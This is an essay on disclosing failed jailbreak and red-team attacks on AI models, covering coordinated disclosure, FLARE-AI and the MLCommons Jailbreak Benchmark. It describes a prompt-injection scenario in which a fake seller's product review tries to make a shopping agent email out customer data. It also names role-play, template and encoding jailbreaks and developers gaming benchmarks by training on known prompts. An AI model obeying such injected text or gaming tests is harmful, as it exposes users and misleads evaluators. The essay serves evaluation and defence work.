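# Publishing Evidence That AI Models Resisted Attack

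## Negative results and security disclosure

Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests and put filters around the models, and security testers attack these safeguards to see whether they work. Computer security has had procedures for decades for reporting the flaws that successful attacks reveal, but no comparable procedure exists for testers whose attacks all fail.

Suppose an outside team spends two weeks attacking a chat assistant. The team is looking for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should stop. It would most like to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. It starts with known attacks, then tries adaptive attacks, which it designs against this assistant's defences. A second model, the judge, scores each response as a success or a failure, and a person spot-checks its scores. After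 4,000 attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts the judge scored as successful) is zero.

The team now has a log and a number, and must decide whom to tell, how much to publish and when. It could tell only the developer, or it could publish anything from one sentence to everything it tried, either immediately or after three months. If even one attack had worked, the team could have followed an established routine for whom to contact and how long to wait. Because every attack failed, it has to devise its own procedure.

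### What counts as a negative result

AI researchers use "negative result" for several different outcomes: an attack fails, a defence brings no improvement, a second team cannot reproduce an attack from an earlier paper, or two systems score about the same in a side-by-side comparison. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, a position essay from TAIRC, a group that works on evaluation reporting, also uses the term for a safety test that reveals unacceptable behaviour. That result is bad for the model, whereas a failed attack is good for the model and bad only for the attacker.

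These cases raise different problems. Reporting that a defence does not help is close to announcing a vulnerability, so existing disclosure rules partly cover it. A failed replication casts doubt on an earlier paper, and a comparison that finds no difference matters mostly to people choosing between products. A failed attack is evidence that a system now in use may be safe in some respect, and security disclosure has no procedure for that kind of evidence. In what follows, "negative result" therefore means only the outcome of a sound test in which an attack did not reach its stated goal against the system under test.

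A negative result applies only to the goal and the system that were tested. If a team wanted complete instructions for something dangerous and got a vague fragment, the result is negative for that goal, but it might have been a success under a weaker one. The system is the version of the model tested, together with its filters and tools at the time.

Soundness is hard to establish, as work on AI agents illustrates. These are models that can use tools and change data on a user's behalf. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 10 open-source agent applications and 46 attack scenarios to study the automated services that companies can use to attack their own agents. When such a service finds no violation, its customer cannot tell whether the agent resisted or the service never triggered an existing weakness.

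In one scenario, set in an online shop, an attacker poses as a third-party seller who can submit a product review, and tries to get a buyer's agent to email him the customer's account and order details. This is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads divert it from its user's task. A separate program checks the outgoing mail for real customer data. If no such mail leaves the shop, the agent may have read the review and ignored the instructions, but the review may also never have reached the agent, or the run may have timed out first. Zhou and colleagues conclude that delivery failures and timeouts do not by themselves show resistance, and that evaluators must separate unsuccessful attacks from runs with too little evidence. They also conclude that an agent's claim to have disclosed private information does not establish a leak. Their own trials are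 two preliminary case studies with a single service, so the paper supports the distinction as a point of method but does not estimate how often real tests fail to make it.

TAIRC also distinguishes negative results from invalid ones. A test is invalid when its method, data, implementation or statistical reasoning is too weak to support any conclusion, and it belongs in a review of methods. Given these distinctions, the two-week campaign could contain all of the following.

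| Term | Meaning | Example from the two-week campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Negative result | A sound test in which the attack did not reach its stated goal | The assistant received the input and refused; the judge scored the refusal correctly |
| Null finding | A study's conclusion that it detected no effect or no reliable difference | No successful attack in 4,000 attempts |
| Inconclusive run | A test whose record cannot show whether the attack succeeded or failed | The connection timed out before an answer arrived |
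| Invalid test | A test whose method, data or scoring is too weak to support any conclusion | The judge counted every long answer as a refusal, whatever its content |

If 600 of the 4,000 attempts timed out, the team has at most 3,400 negative results, and a report of "zero in 4,000" overstates how often the assistant resisted. If the judge was faulty throughout, the team has no negative results.

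### How coordinated disclosure works

A vulnerability, in the sense security practitioners use, is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to make it public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988, first for conventional software and more recently for AI as well. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, set down the centre's experience as a sequence of phases, which can recur or come out of order:

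1. **Discovery.** Someone finds a vulnerability in a product.
2. **Reporting.** The finder informs the vendor in private. A finder who lacks experience, or who falls into a dispute with the vendor, can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. **Validation and triage.** The recipient checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
4. **Remediation.** The vendor develops and tests a fix, ideally a software patch, or at least a way to limit the damage.
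5. **Public awareness.** Vendor and finder exchange a draft, correct each other's errors and publish, often at nearly the same time. The vulnerability usually receives a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same problem.
6. **Deployment.** Users install the fix. A patch that nobody installs protects nobody.

The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, also focuses on vulnerabilities. In the wording that Householder and colleagues quote, vendors and finders "work cooperatively in finding solutions that reduce the risks" from a vulnerability. The standard's goals include getting vendors to address identified vulnerabilities, reducing risk, and giving users enough information to judge the danger to their own systems. A negative result could conceivably serve the last goal, since a user might want to know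 which attacks a system withstood, but even that goal is worded in terms of risks from vulnerabilities.

Governments have since written the practice into law and guidance. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this history in an appendix. In the United States, civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must adopt vulnerability disclosure policies, and the Food and Drug Administration includes coordinated disclosure in its guidance on medical devices. In the European Union, the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up disclosure processes, and the Cyber Resilience Act extends the duty to software manufacturers. The appendix also cites research finding that disclosure by outsiders led vendors to release patches much sooner.

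The embargo is the period between the private report and publication, and it is meant to deny attackers a head start. As Householder and colleagues explain, a public warning without a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until a remedy is available. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which said that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities against victims within a day of disclosure. Defenders have other duties and fixed patching schedules, so they rarely respond that quickly.

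Embargoes have no fixed length. In 2017 Householder and colleagues gave 45 to 90 days as the normal range, with an acknowledgement from the vendor within 24 to 48 hours, and advised both sides to treat any stated deadline as a starting point for negotiation. For researchers who attack language models, Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the parties concerned 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. All these figures are based on the assumption that someone is preparing a fix in the meantime. Whether a delay makes sense for a negative result is a separate dispute.

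Finders also choose how much to reveal. They can keep everything private, let the vendor notify only its customers, publish a partial account without the technical details, or release everything, often with working attack code. Advocates of full disclosure value it because it puts pressure on vendors and lets other researchers confirm the finding. Householder and colleagues note that data on the outcomes of keeping everything private are hard to find because the vulnerabilities are hidden. Unpublished failed attacks are hidden too, so outsiders cannot count them.

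The routine becomes much harder when a vulnerability affects many vendors. Sometimes one supplier's component sits inside other companies' products, and each company must wait for the supplier's repair before it can ship its own. A fix for a library used by Android, for example, might have to pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the handset maker and the network operator, before it reached a phone's owner. In rarer cases several vendors have made the same design mistake independently, and each must write its own repair. Some vendors are then ready to publish while others are still working, and the coordinator has probably overlooked somebody. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists vulnerabilities that affect several vendors with incompatible disclosure policies among the recurring problems. Earlier guidelines from FIRST, an international association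 of security response teams, mainly addressed one finder dealing with one vendor. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reported that FIRST had moved to address cases with many parties. A universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models is one of these harder cases.

These disclosure processes start only when someone has found a vulnerability. Householder and colleagues open their guide by asking the reader to imagine having found one, and they state that discovery work matters for their purposes only if it results in a vulnerability report. They describe disclosure as two questions that participants ask repeatedly: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". A team with 3,400 failed attacks could usefully ask the same questions,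 but the guide has no answers for that case.

### The software precedent: "not affected"

Software security has one established form of negative statement. When a vulnerability in a widely used component becomes public, customers of every company that might have used the component want to know whether that company's products are affected. CERT/CC's public vulnerability notes therefore list a status for individual vendors, which can be "not affected". The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a format that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has promoted, puts the same information into records that software can read. A supplier names a product and a known vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

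In VEX, a supplier who marks a product "not affected" must also choose a justification from a short list or explain in words why the vulnerability has no effect. The list covers five cases: the product does not contain the vulnerable component, it contains the component without the faulty code, the faulty code never runs, the code runs in a way an attacker cannot control, or protections already built into the product block the attack.

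A VEX statement most closely resembles a report of a failed jailbreak when the attack is already public. If researchers have shown that a jailbreak works on one company's model, a second company could state that a given version of its own model is not affected. Like a VEX statement, this would give the product, version, named attack, status and reason. The reason would be harder to establish than it is for software. A software supplier can often confirm by inspection that a piece of code is missing, and an outsider with the right access can check, but nobody can inspect a language model and identify the missing part that would have made the jailbreak work. Of the VEX justifications, only the one about existing protections has a plausible counterpart, such as a filter that catches the attack, and checking that the filter works requires running more attacks.

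The precedent helps the team in the opening example even less. Its 4,000 attempts included attacks it had invented, which have no catalogue number and no known victim. The team also wants to say that a capable attacker looked for a way in and did not find one, which is a broader statement than any VEX record contains.

### Why models fit the scheme badly

Coordinated disclosure fits AI models poorly even when an attack succeeds, for reasons that also apply to negative results. One reason is randomness. A conventional bug is usually either present or absent in a given version of a program, but Longpre and colleagues note that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states because their behaviour is probabilistic. A model may refuse the same request nine times and comply on the tenth, so a report of a flaw has to state how often it occurs. The organisers of a public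 test at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference therefore required participants to prepare statistically valid reports of flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes. A tester who wants to report resistance also needs statistically valid evidence, which a single refusal does not provide.

Unannounced changes to models are another difficulty. Most people use commercial models on the developer's servers and cannot be sure which version answered. The developer can adjust a model or filter without telling anyone. Longpre and colleagues observe that others may be unable to reproduce a successful attack after the developer has dealt with the problem. When an attack fails, a later change may introduce a vulnerability that the testers would have found, and a reader who tries to confirm the result a month later may be attacking a different system.

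Lent and colleagues point out that a weakness may run through the whole model, or that fixing it may require prohibitively expensive retraining. Their example is LAION-5B, a large public collection of images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its publishers took the collection offline, but that did not change models already trained on it, and each model's provider had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk. When no fix is coming, an embargo has no natural end point. Lent and colleagues still recommend disclosure in such cases because it can help people who use the model make an informed choice.

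Disclosure is less straightforward for models that anyone can download, because the organisation that released a model may no longer maintain it. Lent and colleagues suggest that researchers make a best effort to report the problem by writing to the provider or opening an issue on the platform that hosts the model. They also see a conflict between disclosure and the habits of language processing research, because researchers earn credit for testing many models at once, but disclosure requires a personal exchange with each organisation.

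Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024, and found none that declared a coordinated disclosure. Some authors may have contacted a company without mentioning it, and many of the papers attacked older, freely available models such as BERT and RoBERTa, where the need for private notice is less obvious. There are good examples outside the sample. Carlini and colleagues, who extracted part of a commercial model in 2024, reported the weakness to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded. Still, if researchers seldom document how they disclosed a successful attack, a team whose attack failed has few examples to follow.

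### Reporting forms for AI flaws

The most developed attempt to repair this situation is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing forms and reporting schemes, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that reporting was fragmented, with forms ranging from 7 to 53 fields. Eight of the 12 operators coordinated with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. A researcher who found a problem in several companies' models had to work out where to send it and fill in a different form for each company.

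FLARE-AI replaces this with a single submission. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the ordinary process stops and FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. Only a few fields are required: who is reporting, which system is at issue, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Optional fields cover steps for reproducing the problem, statistical evidence and plans for publication. The reporter can just download the finished report, or have the system send it to the developers, government agencies and databases they choose. FLARE-AI does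 not store reports centrally.

CERT, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those who helped develop the design, and several organisations have promised to connect to it. Security researchers tried out early versions by filing real flaws they had found before. It is still unknown whether the system increases the number of reports or speeds up the response to them, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

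Longpre and colleagues describe the scope of their scheme as deliberately broad. It is broad for flaws, but they define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A negative result does not meet that definition and fits none of the four report types. The two-week team could enter its name, the assistant's version and the date, but it would have nothing to enter for the class of flaw or the kinds of impact. The other schemes in the comparison don't cover negative results either, since Longpre and colleagues list their scope as various combinations of vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents.

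In describing how FLARE-AI works with the software format VEX, Longpre and colleagues name three status indicators: exploited, investigating and remediated. They omit "not affected", the only VEX status that amounts to a negative statement. The omission is understandable in a tool for reporting flaws, and the status would not be hard to add. The code is open, adopters can change its categories, and a report of failed attacks would need the existing fields for system, version and statistical evidence anyway.

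## The case for publishing, openly or under controls

A team whose attacks have all failed will find advice both for publishing the results openly and for publishing them under controls. Several writers on science and AI evaluation want researchers to publish sound negative results promptly and in full. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks, publishes summaries and shares the detailed evidence only with reviewers it has authorised. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets out that policy and the test results to which MLCommons applied it.

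Both positions need some adapting before they apply to the two-week team's 3,400 negative results, because neither was designed for failed attacks alone. Advocates of prompt publication mostly discuss experiments and models that perform worse than their makers hoped, and the MLCommons benchmark contains successful attacks as well as failed ones.

### Prompt and full publication

The argument for publishing quickly starts from the purpose of an embargo, which is to give the developer time to fix a flaw. That makes sense for a jailbreak that works. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an essay from August 2026, argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. If every attack failed, the developer has no flaw to fix, and a 90-day embargo would delay the findings without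 any benefit.

TAIRC's *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* asks evaluators to publish when the test was sound, the claim it tested mattered and the report gives readers enough context to interpret the outcome. It accepts delay or partial disclosure for a live vulnerability, privacy, licensing, or a foreseeable risk that nobody can yet reduce. These exceptions will seldom apply to a log of refusals, so under this rule the two-week team should publish as soon as it has checked its work. TAIRC does not draw that conclusion, because its essay is mostly about models that perform worse than expected. TAIRC is also a small group, and its essay argues a position without original data. The group describes its reporting standard as a proposal that it has yet to build or test.

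On licensing, TAIRC distinguishes information that an institution legally cannot disclose from information it has agreed to withhold merely for convenience. It suggests that if a contract blocks the release of findings that bear on public risk, signing it may have been a mistake. This matters for outside testers, who often get access to a model only on the developer's terms.

The premise that a failed attack leaves nothing to fix can be challenged because an attack that one model resists may work on another, and a near miss may show an attacker what to try next. Advocates of publication also have arguments that do not depend on this premise.

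One argument for publishing is that it can reduce repeated work. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that scientists mostly shared what worked because finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than trying again. A language model can now search a large body of failure reports in seconds, so Lee argues that searching has become easier than repeating the work. Lee cites a 2009 estimate by Chalmers and Glasziou that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted, partly because researchers fail to take account of earlier evidence, including unpublished negative results.

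That figure covers research in general and probably overstates the loss in jailbreak testing. Repeating an attack on a chat assistant costs far less than repeating a clinical trial, and a second team that tries the same attacks also checks the first team's result. Still, a team with two weeks and a limited budget would do better to try new attacks, and it needs to know what others have tried to do that.

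Lee argues that researchers should publish failures selectively, because a flood of careless reports could be worse than the present silence, and proposes sorting failures into three types. A methodological failure, roughly an invalid test, comes from a faulty approach and deserves publication only if others are likely to repeat the mistake. A substantive null result, roughly a negative result, comes from a sound experiment and is almost always informative. An ambiguous failure, roughly an inconclusive run, leaves readers unable to tell which of the two it was. Lee has also proposed, but not run, an experiment to test whether failures labelled this way improve a language model's predictions more than unlabelled ones.

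Lee acknowledges that the paper is a conceptual argument without experiments. It leaves open who would do the extra work and how to handle intellectual property and competitive risk. These questions are pressing in security testing, where a commercial tester's methods are part of what it sells.

Another argument for publishing is that some people, including policymakers, rely on the published record without doing research themselves. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time, few people cite them, and funders prefer good news. Policymakers then form their view of AI from an incomplete record. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies that know more than their regulators use that advantage to shape the rules.

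Its main example of the damage unreliable research can do comes from economics. Governments cited a 2010 paper on public debt and growth to support austerity. Other economists who tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors, and the corrected data showed no common trend across countries. The case supports open data more directly than it supports publishing negative results, because the errors were in a published paper and others found them by examining its data.

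Buyers of AI systems have a similar problem. Suppose researchers have published two jailbreaks of one assistant and none of its competitor. The first assistant may be weaker, or more people may have attacked it. Without a record of the failed attacks on each, a buyer cannot tell which explanation is right. TAIRC argues more generally that an evaluation should show the limits of the evidence for a claim, so that a public agency can decide, for instance, whether to confine a system to low-risk drafting.

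### How full is full?

Advocates of publication differ on how much detail a report needs. TAIRC would accept a short evaluation card that states the claim, the system, the date, the method, the uncertainty and any explanation the evaluators could not rule out. It allows evaluators to withhold data or code if they explain why and describe the procedure well enough for an independent reviewer to assess the conclusion. When a later model version changes the result, TAIRC wants the old entry to stay visible with an update attached.

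*2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, argues that the field needs item-by-item evaluation data in as much detail as possible. The best-known precedent in jailbreak research is JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark whose creators, as Maple and colleagues note, required submitters to release their attack material openly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that each entry in the benchmark's public repository includes the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's classifications, and the attack's settings, success rate and number of queries. Anyone can download an entry and check how the judge scored each response.

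Even so, the repository may preserve little about failure. One entry, from March 2024, records an automated attack on Vicuna, an openly available chat model. It lists 4,920 queries and 82 jailbreaks, with a success rate of 82%, which implies that the attack failed on 18 of 100 target requests. The entry also lists 82 submitted prompts, which suggests that it includes none from the 18 failures. The success rate shows how often the attack failed, but readers would need the failed prompts to judge whether the attacker made a serious attempt.

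At least one peer reviewer has asked researchers to release failed attacks. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reprints the reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The submission described jailbreaks that human testers had achieved over several turns of conversation, and it came with a dataset of 2,912 prompts. One reviewer, who recommended acceptance, listed as a weakness that the researchers had released only their successes, and wrote that the failed attempts would still be useful for further analysis or as training data. None of the other three reviewers raised the point, and the conference rejected the paper, so this is hardly a sign of wider demand.

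### Why benchmark operators hold prompts back

That reviewer welcomes the use of failed attacks as training data, but this is a problem for anyone who wants to use the same prompts as a test. A developer who has the exact prompts can train a model to refuse them, which raises the model's score even though a reworded version of the same attack might still succeed. Developers can also tune a model to produce answers that an open judge passes. Maple and colleagues argue that open benchmarks invite both practices, and they cite BenchRisk, a 2025 study by McGregor and colleagues, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

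For failed attacks, training on the published prompts does harm later, when the prompts are reused as a test. A developer gains nothing immediately by training on prompts that its model already refuses. But the two-week team might want to rerun its 3,400 prompts after the next update to see whether the assistant still resists them. If the developer has trained on them by then, another round of refusals would show only that the assistant refuses prompts it was trained on.

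Keeping prompts secret is one of several ways to avoid spoiling a benchmark. JBDistill, another benchmark that Maple and colleagues discuss, generates fresh prompts, and SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and numbers the versions. MLCommons (2026) plans to retire individual prompts and replace them in cycles, with contributors writing new prompts to fill gaps in coverage. The contributors would include the consortium's own staff, volunteers from member organisations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists. A benchmark renewed this way could publish its retired prompts without spoiling the current test, but its maintainers would still have to consider whether those prompts would help attackers.

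The other reason MLCommons gives for holding prompts back is the risk of misuse. Exact prompts and reusable templates can make misuse easier, particularly when an attack transfers between models or works on models that anyone can download, which no developer can fix centrally. Maple and colleagues propose asking whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources someone would need to exploit it.

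### What the MLCommons benchmark tested

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, published in October 2026, is an example of controlled release. It covers eight open-weight systems, whose underlying models anyone can download. MLCommons chose them mainly by number of downloads and allowed at most one model per vendor in each of two size classes. It left out closed commercial systems because their terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing and because it could not control what their operators did with the prompts.

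The test starts with 264 seed prompts, which are plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate and privacy violations. The researchers first gave every system the unaltered seeds, then gave it versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. They implemented 12 attacks but scored only 11, because they found that the judge could not assess one properly. Every attack is a single message, so the benchmark does not test persuasion over a long conversation, adaptive attacks or agents that use tools.

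An automated judge made up of several models scores each response on two scales from 0 to 2. One measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, but for privacy violations and sexual content, only the second scale counts.

Across all systems and hazards, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. More than four-fifths of the responses to attacks still counted as safe. The most effective attacks used role-play and templates (35.7% average success rate) or wrapped the request in a structured format (32.8%). Techniques that mainly altered the surface of the text, such as encoding, had success rates of 12.0% to 14.9%.

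Hazards that the systems handled well in plain form showed the largest increases. Unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. Maple and colleagues suggest that the disguise kept the systems from recognising requests they would otherwise have refused. However, the plain-request figures are based on small numbers. Each hazard had 192 plain responses, from 24 seeds and eight systems, so 1.56% for violent crime means three unsafe responses.

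The judge is a larger source of doubt. On a sample of responses that people had labelled, it rated 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The labels have limits too. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, but one person labelled the remaining 819. Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise but argue that the judge was stable enough to rank systems.

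A reader cannot use the two error rates to correct the published totals. A judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all of them were safe. On the benchmark, the judge flagged 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% without attack. Its error rates there must therefore have differed from those on the labelled sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

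### The resilience gap

MLCommons summarises the effect of the attacks in one number, the resilience gap. MLCommons introduced it in October 2025 with version 0.5 of the benchmark. It is the difference between two shares of safe responses:

Resilience gap = safe responses to plain requests (%) − safe responses to attacks (%)

For violent crime, 98.44% of responses were safe without an attack and 83.33% with one, a gap of 15.11 percentage points. The average gap across all hazards and systems was 7.57 points. The three smaller systems averaged a gap of about 21 points, but three systems are too few to establish that small models are generally easier to jailbreak.

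The gap measures how much an attack changes a system's behaviour, so readers also need the underlying rates. A system that gave unsafe answers to 40% of plain requests and 41% of disguised ones would have a gap of one percentage point and would still be dangerous. A high starting rate also leaves less room for an attack to raise it.

The most instructive negative results came from three of the larger systems, Google's Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which gave a smaller share of unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. For a fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the share was 3.3 points higher under attack. In earlier MLCommons tests, all 39 models scored worse under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings. The two sets of tests used different models, seeds, attacks and judges, so the change does not show that models have become safer.

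Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including that a system may have given a harmless answer because it didn't understand the disguised request. Earlier research on encoded prompts found that weaker models cannot follow the instructions at all, while more capable ones follow them and become vulnerable unless their safety training covers the disguise. This explanation fits the low success rate of encoding attacks, but it fits less well for three systems from the larger size class.

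The judge may also have been wrong. Some attackers ask for the answer in code or in an unusual format, and a judge that cannot read it may mark harmful content as safe. The record would then show that the system resisted an attack that had succeeded.

Another possibility is that the systems recognised the jailbreak itself. A developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known attack, whatever the message asks for. Such a model would do better on disguised requests than on plain ones. It would be protected against familiar techniques, but it might also refuse harmless requests in the same form and remain vulnerable to unfamiliar techniques. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading resilience scores alongside measures of capability, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." They also mention genuine robustness and the settings used to generate the responses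 as possible causes.

The current results do not show which of these explanations is right. MLCommons is considering separate tests for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form and refusals triggered by its harmful content, and it plans a better judge for version 1.1. The negative gaps are good news for the three developers only if the favourable explanations are right.

### What MLCommons publishes and what it withholds

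MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v1.0* names all eight systems in its published results, whereas v0.5 removed the names. Developers received 14 days' notice. Under the consortium's policy, they could have declined publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Maple and colleagues describe a distinction that divides the rest of the material into two groups.

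| Material | Public | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each system | Overall grade and resilience gap | Breakdown by hazard and by attack category |
| Pooled results | Rates for each hazard and each attack category, across all systems | – |
| Attacks | Broad categories and how the researchers selected them | Identity of each attack, disguised prompts, code |
| Judge | Stages, scoring scales, rules for a violation, error rates | Component models, instructions, decision thresholds |
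| Test records | – | Prompts and responses, human labels, scores |

MLCommons uses two principles to decide what to release. First, it treats every disclosure as irreversible, because it cannot recall a result once others have copied it, whereas it can still release withheld information later. Second, it judges each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from its release, even if the typical harm would be mild. For each hazard, the researchers considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content has any lawful use, how capable the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or material resources.

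For indiscriminate weapons, the worst outcome is catastrophic and hard to contain, and the need for specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles to building them. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish anything more detailed on this hazard than rates pooled across all systems. Child sexual exploitation received equally close scrutiny because the content has no lawful purpose, but MLCommons expects to publish results for individual systems in a later release. Child-safety experts advised that these results would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

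A member organisation argued that findings this sensitive carry an obligation of accuracy, and MLCommons agreed to publish results for a single system and hazard only with a stated margin of error. Version 1.0 cannot supply one. Each such baseline would rest on 24 plain requests, so a single response would move it by about four percentage points. The judge also gives only a yes or no, with no level of confidence, so any margin would reflect the sample size but not the judge's mistakes. MLCommons therefore withheld the breakdown for all 11 hazards. Outside the weapons category, the main obstacle to publication is the quality of the measurement, and a better judge and more seeds could remove it.

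This reasoning fits less well with publishing overall gaps for named systems. The same judge produced those figures, and its unknown errors may explain why three are negative. MLCommons can answer that an overall baseline uses 264 requests instead of 24, and that comparing systems with a fixed reference system cancels some of the judge's errors. But Maple and colleagues concede that the errors may vary between systems and types of attack, in which case they would not cancel fully.

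Restricted evidence is useful only if somebody outside the project examines it. MLCommons says that authorised auditors and researchers can see the complete record, including the attacks, responses and scores, under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues also suggest confidential appendices, third-party verification and timestamped submissions, which would let researchers prove they found an attack first without publishing it. So far, the only review they report is one member organisation's review of the attack implementations. That is a limited check on a project whose contributors include a researcher at Google DeepMind and whose eight systems include two from Google. An outside audit would be more convincing, although this overlap does not suggest that anyone skewed the results.

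MLCommons also hopes to influence how others disclose results. It took part in a joint expert contribution on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document of the international standards committee for AI, and plans to make more contributions. These are proposals that the committee can adopt or reject.

### Where the positions meet and where they divide

Both sides want evaluators to report how they tested and what the test could not show. Maple and colleagues do this even when it is awkward. For example, they disclose that they used one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to generate prompts for one attack, which may have made that model look worse than it should.

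*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists in detail what such a report requires. Testers should state when they stop an attack and keep every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries. They should identify the version of the judge and keep any output it could not interpret. If an attack gets five answers to each request, testers should compare it with the plain request asked once and asked five times, because repetition alone may get a model to comply. Most of these recommendations concern what testers record and keep, so a team could follow them with either a public or a restricted archive.

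The two sides also agree about live flaws. If one of the two-week team's attacks had worked, TAIRC would send it through coordinated disclosure, and MLCommons would withhold the operational details.

JailbreakBench, MLCommons and TAIRC differ on whether to publish the prompts, with TAIRC closer to MLCommons. The two-week team would publish its attack material under JailbreakBench's rule. Under the MLCommons rules, it would describe the types of attack, publish its success rate and the judge's error rate, and keep the log for auditors. The argument about training supports withholding any prompts the team plans to reuse. It is weaker for a single campaign that nobody plans to repeat, where the remaining objection is that the prompts might help an attacker.

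Evaluators also disagree about how much detail to publish on individual systems. A customer deciding whether to use Kimi K2.6 in a service for teenagers would want its results on self-harm, but MLCommons publishes only the system's overall figures and a self-harm rate averaged over eight systems. Other evaluators publish results for named systems even in the most sensitive areas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Buyers can use such a ranking to find the strongest safeguards, but it also shows attackers which are weakest.

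The dispute over timing is now about whether to publish uncertain results, rather than about giving a developer time for repairs. MLCommons delays its detailed results until it can measure them better, while TAIRC would have evaluators publish an important result as inconclusive when the evidence cannot distinguish between plausible explanations. The negative gaps would be a good case for TAIRC's approach, because outsiders with access to the responses could check whether the judge had misread them. MLCommons can point out that a preliminary figure about a named system and a serious hazard may go on circulating long after its caveats are forgotten. But its rule of judging by the worst realistic harm applies only to what it releases. The policy has no comparable test for withholding results, although a hospital or public agency that chooses a weak system for lack of detailed results may also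 suffer irreversible harm.

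## The case for distrusting reports that a defence held

Sceptics in security research doubt that readers gain anything from a report of resistance, even a sound one. TAIRC and MLCommons both assume that readers do, though they differ over how much of a test to release. The sceptics argue that calling a system secure is a claim about every attack anyone could mount on it, and a test covers only some of those attacks. A failed attack therefore shows little about security, but readers take it as an assurance, so a published report can give them a false sense of safety.

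### Why a break proves more than a failed attack

The premise about every possible attack has a long history in the study of machine-learning defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing such defences, call robustness "a negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack can bypass it. The two opposing claims have different logical forms:

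- **Secure:** every attack within the defence's scope fails.
- **Insecure:** at least one attack within the defence's scope succeeds.

One successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but a failed attack rules out only that attack. For a chat assistant, there are more possible messages than anyone could try.

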